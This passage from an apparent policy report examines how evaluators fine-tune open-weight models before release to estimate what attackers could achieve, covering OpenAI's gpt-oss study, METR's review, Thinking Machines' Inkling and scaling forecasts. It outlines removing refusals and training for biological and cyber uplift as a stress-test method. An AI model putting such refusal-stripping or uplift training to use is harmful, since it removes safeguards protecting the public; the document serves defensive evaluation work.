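K(t) = K₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. If h is 8, a $1 million result costs $125,000 after two years. It would then be within reach of many groups that could not have afforded it on the day of release.

The eight-month figure is an assumption that nobody has established for agent training. A result costs the price of a chip-hour times the number of chip-hours it needs, and that price has recently risen. SemiAnalysis reports that an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Repeating DeepSWE's training run would have cost about $15,700 at the first price and $21,700 at the second. Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price by 17% in October 2026. H100 and H200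 prices rose again in the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Newer chips do not necessarily lower the cost. Nebius charges 1.9 times as much for an hour on a B200 as on an H100, so switching saves money only if the B200 finishes the job more than 1.9 times as fast.

If the price of a chip-hour kept rising at its October-to-March rate, it would go up by 68% in eight months. The cost of a result could then halve over the same period only if the number of chip-hours needed fell by about 70%. Improvements in methods, ready-made environments and teachers might achieve that. Cursor's automatically generated tasks and Z.ai's use of agents to build environments are signs of such improvement, but neither company has published a rate of improvement.

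The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. This estimate doesn't measure attacker budgets, but it does show how quickly an ability that was unavailable at any price can become free to download.

An evaluator can rearrange the formula to calculate how much to spend now to represent a later attacker. The table shows the results for an attacker who will have $50,000.

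| Time after release | Cost halves every 8 months | Cost halves every 24 months | Cost stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $141,000 | $71,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 years | $400,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 years | $1.13 million | $141,000 | $50,000 |

After three years, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the assumed rate matters as much as the choice of attacker. A larger budget is also an imperfect substitute for future methods, since spending eight times as much on today's methods does not reproduce those of two years from now.

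How far ahead a test should look depends on how long the model will remain worth attacking or adapting. People lose interest in a model once they can get a better one for free. GLM-5.2 had a stronger successor within about two months. On that evidence, even two years would be a long horizon for a leading model.

A developer should still be cautious about relying on successors, which may not appear, especially if other developers or governments become more reluctant to publish weights. Some models also stay in use because they are small or unusually good at one thing. Two years seems a reasonable default, with a longer period for a model that has no close rival.

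Repeating the test each year would also help. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. They also note that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem, including hosting sites and software companies, would have to respond. These groups would need as much warning as possible.

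### Measuring the ceiling at several budgets

Developers sometimes have good reason to complain that a large enough fine-tuning budget makes any model dangerous. If the budget is unlimited, a test measures the state of the art instead of the released model. Even at $50 million, the result might depend more on the attacker than on the model.

Evaluators can deal with this by measuring the ceiling at several budgets and reporting the whole curve. Take two imaginary chat models with these scores on the same agent tasks:

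| Training budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 26% | 5% |
| $50,000 | 38% | 12% |
| $1 million | 45% | 43% |

A hobbyist can turn model A into a modest agent over a weekend, while doing the same with model B takes a backer with far more than $50,000. A test of the shipped models would show no difference between them, and a test at $1 million would show very little. Model B is safer in private hands, at least for now. Under the third principle, that safety advantage largely disappears if a company is willing to spend $1 million on either model and publish the result.

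One useful number from such a curve is the smallest budget at which the ceiling reaches a chosen level τ:

B(τ) = min {B : C(B) ≥ τ}

For τ = 25%, the budget is at most $1,000 for model A. For model B, it appears to be between $50,000 and $1 million, though a better method might lower it. These figures are easy to interpret because readers can compare them directly with what different outsiders can spend.

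Researchers already report similar curves for other attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the risk from repeated attacks on a model against the average computation used per prompt. It reports how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% risk, along with the area under the curve. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing safeguards, follows a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarises it in a single integral. Such summaries make models easier to rank, but curves with different shapes can have the same area, and a release decision depends on where the curve rises.

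Adding points at $1,000 and $50,000 to the curve raises the cost of a $1 million test by about 5%. Evaluators can also save copies of the model during the $1 million run and score those, although a copy saved at $50,000 may be weaker than a model from a run planned for that budget. Since an attacker with a higher budget can do anything a lower budget allows, each point should show the best result at that cost or less.

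*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* recommends raising the limits on an attack until performance stops improving. This is sensible, but performance can appear to level off because evaluators tested the larger budgets less thoroughly. If they made twenty attempts at $1,000 and only one at $1 million, the $1,000 result would be fairly close to the best possible at that budget, while the $1 million result might be far below the best possible at that larger budget. The curve would then look flatter than it should. Reporting the number of runs and the methods tried at each budget would let readers allow for this.

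Evaluators should also choose the budgets before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could stop just short of the point where the score jumps. Zhang proposes fixing the assumed adversary in advance for a similar reason, and compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers and economists write before a trial. Few developers would pay for a test at $50 million, so most would have to estimate that end of the curve from cheaper runs.

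## How evaluators fine-tune a model before release

How close evaluators come to a model's capability ceiling on a given budget depends on how well they use it. When they measure the result, they also have to separate new skill from luck and leaked answers. The fullest published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which appeared with the model in August 2025.

### The steps of a test

Suppose the developer of the chat model that completed 4% of a set of agent tasks wants to know what an outsider with $50,000 could make of it. A sound test would go roughly like this:

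1. State the threat model. The evaluators write down who the outsider is, what resources that person has, and what result would be worrying. They do this before any training.
2. Choose the target tasks. These should resemble the work of concern, leave plenty of room for improvement, and let a computer grade each attempt. Software repair would suit a test of general agency.
3. Split the tasks into three sets. The model trains on one set, the evaluators use a validation set to make their choices, and they leave the final set untouched until the end. If the model can search the web, they block pages that contain the answers.
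4. Train the model with the tools it will use, such as a terminal or a browser. If it refuses some of the tasks, the evaluators deal with that first, because a refused attempt earns no reward to learn from.
5. Tune the scaffold on the validation set, to avoid a false low score like the first Japanese result for GLM-5.3.
6. Decide when to stop. The evaluators save copies during training and keep the one with the best validation score, since a model can go on memorising its training tasks while it gets worse at new ones.
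7. Score the final set. The shipped model, the trained model and some comparison models all attempt it under the same conditions.
8. Ask outsiders to review the method, early enough that their advice can still change the experiment.

The size of the final set limits how small a gain the test can detect. At a score of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 60 tasks and about 4.5 with 400. A developer with only 60 tasks could miss a real gain of several points.

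### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three types of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a level called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wallace and colleagues examined whether an outsider with a seven-figure computing budget could train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. They called their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

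The evaluators compared the original model with a version trained only to stop refusing, and with versions also trained for skill in one of the two domains, so that they could tell how much of any gain came from the loss of refusals. The training to stop refusing brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% with little effect on general ability. To train for skill in each domain, they mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

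In biology, the evaluators trained the model to search the web as it worked, because OpenAI had found that browsing raised scores on biology tests. Early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added training examples for that skill.

The model improved substantially on several biology tests. The clearest improvement was on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned model remained weak at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which tests that skill.

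The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

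Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of a browser. An evaluator with far less money could therefore have found much of that gain without assembling specialist data. Running several copies of the model and taking their most common answer added nothing.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so OpenAI itself had to compare them with gpt-oss.

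### Almost no gain in cybersecurity

The cyber test used capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to obtain a hidden string called the flag. The training set contained 264 challenges, some at high-school or college level and others unrated. The researchers used the public benchmark Cybench as the validation set to decide when to stop training, and removed challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

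The model had a browser, and many solutions to these puzzles are on the web, so the researchers used o3 to list websites with solutions and blocked all of them. They also blocked any page that contained the flag and, in most cases, any page that named the challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser.

Training made almost no difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports a final score 3 points below o3's. Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI's paper suggests that models had some success with hints, but its card reports none.

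The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions and chose among them. No method added more than four percentage points.

They then estimated how far sheer repetition would get an attacker. If attempts at a challenge were independent, the pass@k formula given earlier would apply. But a model that fails once often fails again in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues used a version that gives repeated attempts less weight:

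pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each further attempt adds. At α = 1, the attempts are independent. At α = 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. After fitting p and α to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

This figure is a rough extrapolation, since the main scores allowed only 12 attempts. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100% with enough attempts. If some challenges are beyond the model, it would need more than 367 attempts or might never reach 75%. The researchers note that hundreds of attempts could be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but would probably deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live system.

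Removing refusals and letting the model browse had both helped in biology but did little on the cyber tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues describe most failures as failures of general agentic ability that had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made tool-use errors, neglected hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. The researchers were not surprised that specialised training added little, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent.

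### What OpenAI left out

Besides the gaps in their training data, the researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated what a determined outsider could do. Their scaffolds were simple, and other work has found that better results are possible with scaffolds that track progress and delegate subtasks to other agents. An outsider could also add specialised security software, combine gpt-oss with other models, or restore some of the biology text that OpenAI filtered out of the pre-training data.

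OpenAI trained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, without the same reduction in biology data, but it did no better on biology tests. This suggests that restoring that data would not bring a quick gain, though it does not rule one out, because the two models may differ in other ways.

OpenAI describes the biology test as a measure of "upper-bound capabilities", but says its results on the security challenges are probably lower bounds. "Lower bound" is the better description of both sets of results, since neither test covered everything an outsider might try.

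OpenAI also chose not to fine-tune the model for self-improvement. To reach High in that area, a model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tested the released model and the version without refusals on software and research tasks, and both fell well short of that threshold. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already trained on many such tasks, so its elicitation gap was probably small.

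The researchers attributed the weak cyber results to general agentic failings but did not report trying to fix those failings with more training on general agent work. For a test of agency, this is the most important omission. They may have been right that little remained to gain, since the released gpt-oss-120b was already a competent agent, scoring 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting. But GLM-5.2 had also had a great deal of agentic training before Z.ai improved it further, and only an experiment could have shown whether gpt-oss had similar room to improve.

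### METR's review

OpenAI sought outside comments on its method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss afterwards, so the reviewers could still influence them.

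METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows:

| Subject | Recommended | Adopted | Urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did. In its card, OpenAI gives only combined figures for all reviewers. It acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers called urgent.

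Several of the urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA. METR considered that test especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. OpenAI also added the training examples on protocol errors in response to the review. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. The version trained only to stop refusing helps to separate them.

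OpenAI turned down a request to use best-of-several scaffolding in all its evaluations because it expected little benefit. It also declined to measure how much an open model would help someone who already has a closed one and needs help only with tasks the closed one refuses. OpenAI said it would learn little from this comparison because closed models hardly ever refused its harmless stand-in tasks. That is a fair point about those tasks, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' question for truly malicious ones.

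OpenAI only partly met the request for clear criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. It has published some expert scores as indications, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a test of protocol errors that OpenAI built from experts' unpublished laboratory work. But it has not explained how many of these scores a model would have to pass to be rated High. Readers can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts on some tests, but not what result would have made OpenAI withhold the weights. METR suggests that a developer could at least show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations that depend on them.

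METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. METR reports that its conclusions did not change. Because METR reviewed the method and did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing it, the review is not an independent measurement of what gpt-oss could do after fine-tuning.

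### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and the lighter Inkling-Small. It tested them with its own evaluations, help from outside organisations, and the fine-tuning study described earlier. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the study's framework but followed only the first half, removing the models' refusals. It does not describe any training to improve the models' skill at the tasks themselves.

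Thinking Machines also published far less about the experiment. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers it in one sentence, which mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" and their purpose, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats that sentence. The company gives no scores or budget for these variants, so readers cannot judge how hard it tried or how close the results came to a worrying level. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the Inkling card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US developers.

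Inkling's outside testing was broader than OpenAI's. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and cyber skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. All four had early access to the model. Thinking Machines presents the fine-tuning as its own work, separate from the outside testing.

The company covered agentic ability under loss of control. It found Inkling well behind leading public models in agentic ability, but reports no attempt to improve that ability by training. As released, Inkling solved 77.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Inkling-Small solved 80.2%, so both could already act as agents.

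Such a finding can quickly go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small, announced on November 5, scored 46% on AutomationBench-AA, compared with 5% for Inkling-Small. The difference is not an elicitation gap, because Inkling 2 Small is a new model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says it has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and describes improvements to pre-training as well as reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The July study therefore provides no assurance about the November model, which needed its own test.

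### What other developers publish

The reviews by Casper and colleagues and by Paskov and colleagues suggest that published tests of this type were rare until at least the spring of 2026. Several strong open-weight models have since come out, including Kimi K3 and K3.1, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on December 1 with a long comparison of benchmark scores and a promise that customers could adapt the model with their own data. Those scores don't show whether Amazon tried malicious fine-tuning.

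On AutomationBench-AA, which Amazon lists as a test of professional work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3%, Ergo 70.0%, GLM-5.3 62.2% and Mistral Large 4 57.8%. Evaluators no longer need to fine-tune these models to find out whether they can become agents. But on Terminal-Bench Science, the same four scored 35.7%, 21.3%, 5.7% and 3.1%. A buyer or regulator might want to know how much of that shortfall an outsider could remove by fine-tuning, and at what price.

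A model card could state, in half a page, the resources an outsider is assumed to have and the model's scores on held-out tasks before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI published some of this information for gpt-oss but withheld the amount of training.

### Who can afford the work

Chips are unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the lower of the two H100 prices used earlier, $1 million would buy roughly a sixth of that, and $50,000 would buy less than 1%. A company that can pay for the original training can therefore afford a serious attempt at further training.

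The people needed for this work may be hard to find. To interpret its biology scores, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer ProtocolQA and another 12 answer TroubleshootingBench. Other specialists wrote 52 laboratory protocols from their own experience, with three questions for each. A small developer would struggle to recruit such a group, and few of its engineers are likely to have run reinforcement learning on security tasks. Shared tasks and expert scores would help, though the tasks used for the final test would have to stay private to remain useful.

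Outside evaluators face a higher barrier because they don't already own the machines. The full-precision version of Inkling needs 16 H200 chips just to run, which costs about $86 an hour, or $2,070 a day, at Nebius's prices. Training costs more. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Many more independent groups may therefore be able to test one model than another, even when the two pose similar risks.

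AI may reduce the routine work of fine-tuning. In a demonstration in Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, wrote the training data and the evaluation, ran the training on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The goal was harmless and one line of code could check it, which is far easier than deciding what counts as dangerous biological help. Still, an evaluator who can delegate the setup of each run can try more methods on the same budget.

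### What outsiders need before release

Anyone can repeat the test once the weights are public, but by then the result cannot prevent the release. An independent check that could affect the decision requires access before release, and outsiders had different kinds of access in these two cases. SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already fine-tuned, while METR reviewed plans and records. Inkling's testers had access to the model itself.

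For a full replication, evaluators would need to train the model, either on their own copy of the weights or through a fine-tuning service. If they had a version without refusals, they wouldn't have to spend part of their budget removing refusals, which the developer has already done. They would need to know what the model had trained on, or they might unknowingly test it on tasks it had already seen. They would also need permission to publish an unwelcome result.

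Reviewing the developer's fine-tuning method costs much less than having an outside team fine-tune the model, and it can catch serious mistakes, as METR's questions about ProtocolQA did. But a review cannot show what the developer would have found with a different method. A developer that wants to release a model also has a motive to stop training once the scores look acceptable. Even one attempt by an outside team using a different method would guard against that better than more comments on the same experiment.

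Time is a separate constraint, and it can come from the release schedule as well as from limits like OpenAI's 14 business days. Thinking Machines opened Inkling 2 Small to fine-tuning on Tinker on November 5 and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A single training run for the DeepSWE agent took six days, so an outside group that started on November 5 could have finished about one run of that length before the planned release, with little time to improve on it.

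A longer hosted period would make Tinker practical for such tests. Thinking Machines proposes fine-tuning access for vetted defenders and direct access to a model's internals for vetted safety researchers. It also plans grants for safety work on Tinker. Evaluators who depend on the developer for both access and money will find it harder to be critical, so funding from elsewhere would be better.

### The danger of making the model worse on purpose

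A successful malicious fine-tuning test produces a model with the abilities the evaluators were worried about. Someone could steal it, an employee could leak it, or it could do damage during training. The risk is greatest before release, when no outsider can yet build an equivalent. The risk was probably small in OpenAI's case, because training hardly improved the cyber model and the biology model was no better overall than o3, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

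OpenAI kept its fine-tuned weights private and described its methods only in outline. Wallace and colleagues judged that, at that level of detail, the benefits of openness outweighed the risk of helping an adversary. Without the weights and full methods, other developers cannot repeat the test exactly. One remedy would be to give the full record to a few trusted reviewers and publish the scores and the cost.

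Evaluators can also run the test in ways that reduce the danger. They can keep the model on isolated machines, limit the number of copies, and delete the weights after recording the results. They can stop training once the model passes the level that would block its release, because a higher score would not change the decision. OpenAI largely replaced dangerous tasks with harmless ones, such as finding errors in ordinary laboratory protocols. This makes the test safer but leaves more doubt about what the score means for a real attack.

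A test of general agency can avoid much of this problem. To find out whether a chat model can learn to use tools and complete long tasks, evaluators can train it to fix spreadsheet bugs and then score it on other software repairs. The trained model still needs protection, since Hahm and colleagues found that training models as agents on harmless tasks made them complete more harmful ones. But it would resemble the coding agents that companies already train and sell, and evaluators could publish the full method.

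## Forecasting agent performance from small training runs

Evaluators can rarely spend as much on fine-tuning as they assume an outsider will. A developer that tests a model with $50,000 of computing time may want to know what someone could do with $1 million. In practice, it can train the model at several small budgets, fit a curve to the scores and extend the curve to the larger budget. Such forecasts have been accurate for mathematics problems when the target budget was only slightly larger than those tested, but there is much less evidence on how well they work for agents.

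### A curve that levels off

A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, and reinforcement learning often stops helping well before that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore used a curve that flattens out:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^k)

- C is the computing time spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours. It has nothing to do with the capability ceiling C(B).
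- R(C) is the expected score after that much training, and R₀ is the score at the start.
- A is the score that the curve approaches if training continues indefinitely.
- Cmid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- k sets how steeply the score rises around Cmid. The paper's own letter for it is B, which here already stands for the attacker budget.

Plotted against the logarithm of C, this gives an S-shape, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau.

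Khatri and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics problems, with some coding. They measured scores on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, with 16 attempts at each. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to an 8-billion-parameter model's scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then kept training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the fitted curve, which had an A of 64.5%. Later scores also matched the forecasts for a larger model, fitted up to 16,000 hours and checked at 45,000, and for a series of shorter runs, fitted up to 8,000 hours and checked at 16,000. When they repeated one run three times, the estimates of A varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they treat 2 points as the margin of error.

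These forecasts were easier than they sound. The fitted values imply that the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered a further rise of about 3 points at most. For the larger model and the standard shorter run, about 90% of the gain had come before the forecast began. Evaluators with a small budget are more likely to be near the bottom of the curve and have to predict most of the rise.

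### Three futures from the same early scores

Suppose a chat model completes 10% of a set of agent tasks, and evaluators can afford 4,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which cost about $11,000 at the lower of the two H100 prices used earlier. They measure the model's score after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours and try to fit a curve to the results.

With C in thousands of GPU-hours, curve one has A = 60, Cmid = 16 and k = 1. Curve two has A = 35, Cmid = 5.6 and k = 1.2. Both start from R₀ = 10.

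| GPU-hours | Curve one | Curve two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| 2,000 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 4,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 8,000 | 26.7% | 25.1% |
| 16,000 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| 32,000 | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| 64,000 | 50.0% | 33.7% |

At the three budgets the evaluators tried, the curves differ by less than 0.2 points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the margin of error at a score of 20% is about 3.5 points. Repeating the measurements would hardly help, since detecting even the largest of those differences would take roughly 250,000 graded attempts. The difference becomes detectable only at about 16,000 hours, four times the most the evaluators could use.

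At 64,000 hours, or about $175,000, the curves are 16 points apart. If the developer considers a score of 40% worrying, curve one predicts that a small company could afford to reach it, while curve two predicts that the same training method could not reach it at any budget.

A third curve, with A = 100, Cmid = 34 and k = 0.97, stays within about 0.2 points of the other two at the tested budgets and reaches 68% at 64,000 hours. The early scores show how fast the model is improving but give almost no information about where the improvement will stop. A high ceiling that the model approaches slowly looks the same as a low ceiling that it approaches quickly, until the rise begins to slow.

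The forecast can also depend heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, R(C) = A − D / C^k, where D is a constant, to scores from their 100,000-GPU-hour run. Using the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the scores before 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the real scores levelled off near 65%. This is good evidence for the S-shaped curve, at least for that type of training, since the power law was badly wrong even with 50,000 GPU-hours of data.

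Each curve also applies to only one training recipe. In the same study, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, and one based on a widely used method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Even an exact forecast for the evaluator's own recipe can therefore be lower than the capability ceiling C(B), which covers every recipe within the budget.

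### How well forecasts have held up

A developer that has trained the same design in several sizes could experiment on the small versions and extrapolate to the large one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this on mathematics problems with the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They described the results with

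log L = E(N) − s(N) · log C, where s(N) = s_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, N is its size, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope s(N) measures how quickly training removes errors. It grows with size but approaches a limit, s_max, reaching half of that limit at size N₀. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. They also predicted the later part of a training run from the early part, and the same formula fitted Llama models.

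This formula has no ceiling below 100%, because each doubling of computing time always removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. It should therefore become too optimistic at some point, as the power law did for Khatri and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics barely improved coding and science scores and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles, so a forecast for one kind of task can't be used for another.

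They also found that, for a fixed total amount of training, reusing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but reusing it 100 times did. If the same holds for agent tasks, having few training tasks would limit an outsider less than it seems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the saturating curve with a straight line, in which every doubling of computing time adds the same number of points. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much computing time as at step 200.

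Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. After that they diverged. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off, so the saturating curve better forecast its average score and its scores on several individual tests. A fairly small change in the training data changed which formula gave the better forecast, and an evaluator could not have known from the first 200 steps which to choose.

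Cheng and colleagues also explain this mathematically. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, they prove that both formulas approximate the same process over a limited stretch of training, with an error that grows with the square of the stretch's length. Either formula should therefore fit closely over a short range, so a close fit there is little reason to trust it further out. In the example above, a straight line through the scores at 2,000 and 4,000 hours gives a fourth forecast for 64,000 hours, about 38%.

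The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Scores on individual benchmarks were also more erratic than the average. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually worry about a specific ability, such as writing exploits.

Research outside language models has extrapolated much further from small runs. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Playing a game takes many actions in a row, so in this respect it is closer to agent work than answering a mathematics problem is. They fitted their curves to runs that used little computation and predicted the results of runs that used 10 and 100 times as much.

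Forecasts were good only after the measure of success changed from average game score to Elo, the rating system used in chess. Average score extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax a simple curve did not fit even the existing results. For the Elo ratings, two trained networks were treated as opponents, and whichever scored higher on the same level won. The predicted win rates were off by about 6% at 10 times the computation. At 100 times, they were about 11% too high in both games.

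Evaluators of language models could also look for a smoother measure, but Elo would not show whether any model can finish a dangerous task, because it only ranks trained models against each other.

Craftax also produced a reversal, in which a larger network led a smaller one at one budget, fell behind at three times that budget, and led again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the networks gave up fighting enemies when they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, and that the larger network's extra capacity was of little use because the networks were replacing one skill with another instead of adding a new one. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law could hold for every reinforcement learning environment. A language model that switched between ways of working during training might produce a similar kink, and a curve fitted around the kink would give the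 wrong trend.

### A forecast for language-model agents

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) comes closest to what a release evaluator needs. The researchers used a language model to write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and messaging services, with more than 10,000 functions for an agent to call. They generated 458,752 tasks in these apps, had GLM-5.2 attempt them, and kept its successful attempts as training examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of four sizes on different selections of these examples, producing 849 models, and tested them on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools.

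To test their forecasts, they set aside the quarter of the runs that used the most computation and fitted a formula to the others. The runs set aside used up to 16 times as much computation as any in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on a normalised score. A simpler formula based only on the number of tasks had an error of 0.1706, about six times as large.

The better formula accounted for what the training data contained. As the budget grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks that used the same tools. An evaluator who extrapolates from small-budget tests with one fixed type of task would therefore tend to underestimate what an outsider could achieve by spending a larger budget on more varied data.

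This is encouraging evidence that forecasts can work for agents, but the study used only supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning in every setting would have cost too much. In the Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct case described earlier, reinforcement learning supplied most of the gain. Training 849 models is also an expensive way to avoid one costly run. It would make more sense for several developers to share such a formula, if it held for models other than Qwen3.5.

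### Forecasts with little or no training

Evaluators could save even more if they could predict from a model's existing behaviour how well it would respond to training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASAP, a method that gives raw pretrained models the interface they lack for agent work without changing their weights.

ASAP treats the agent's work as a document for the model to continue. Each document starts with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps did not give away the solution. The raw model then continues in the usual scaffold loop. If it submits its work without having edited anything, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint. The document's format made a large difference. On 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, one Qwen model solved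 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% with a looser mixture of notes and tagged commands.

Qin and colleagues gave four of the models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples to test whether the results help predict later performance. The scores are for single attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Raw, with ASAP | After light fine-tuning | Gain in points |
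|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 3.2 |

The four models stayed in the same order. That would happen by chance one time in 24, and Qin and colleagues describe it only as a consistency check. The uneven gains are more of a problem for forecasting, because the two weakest models gained about four times as much as the other two.

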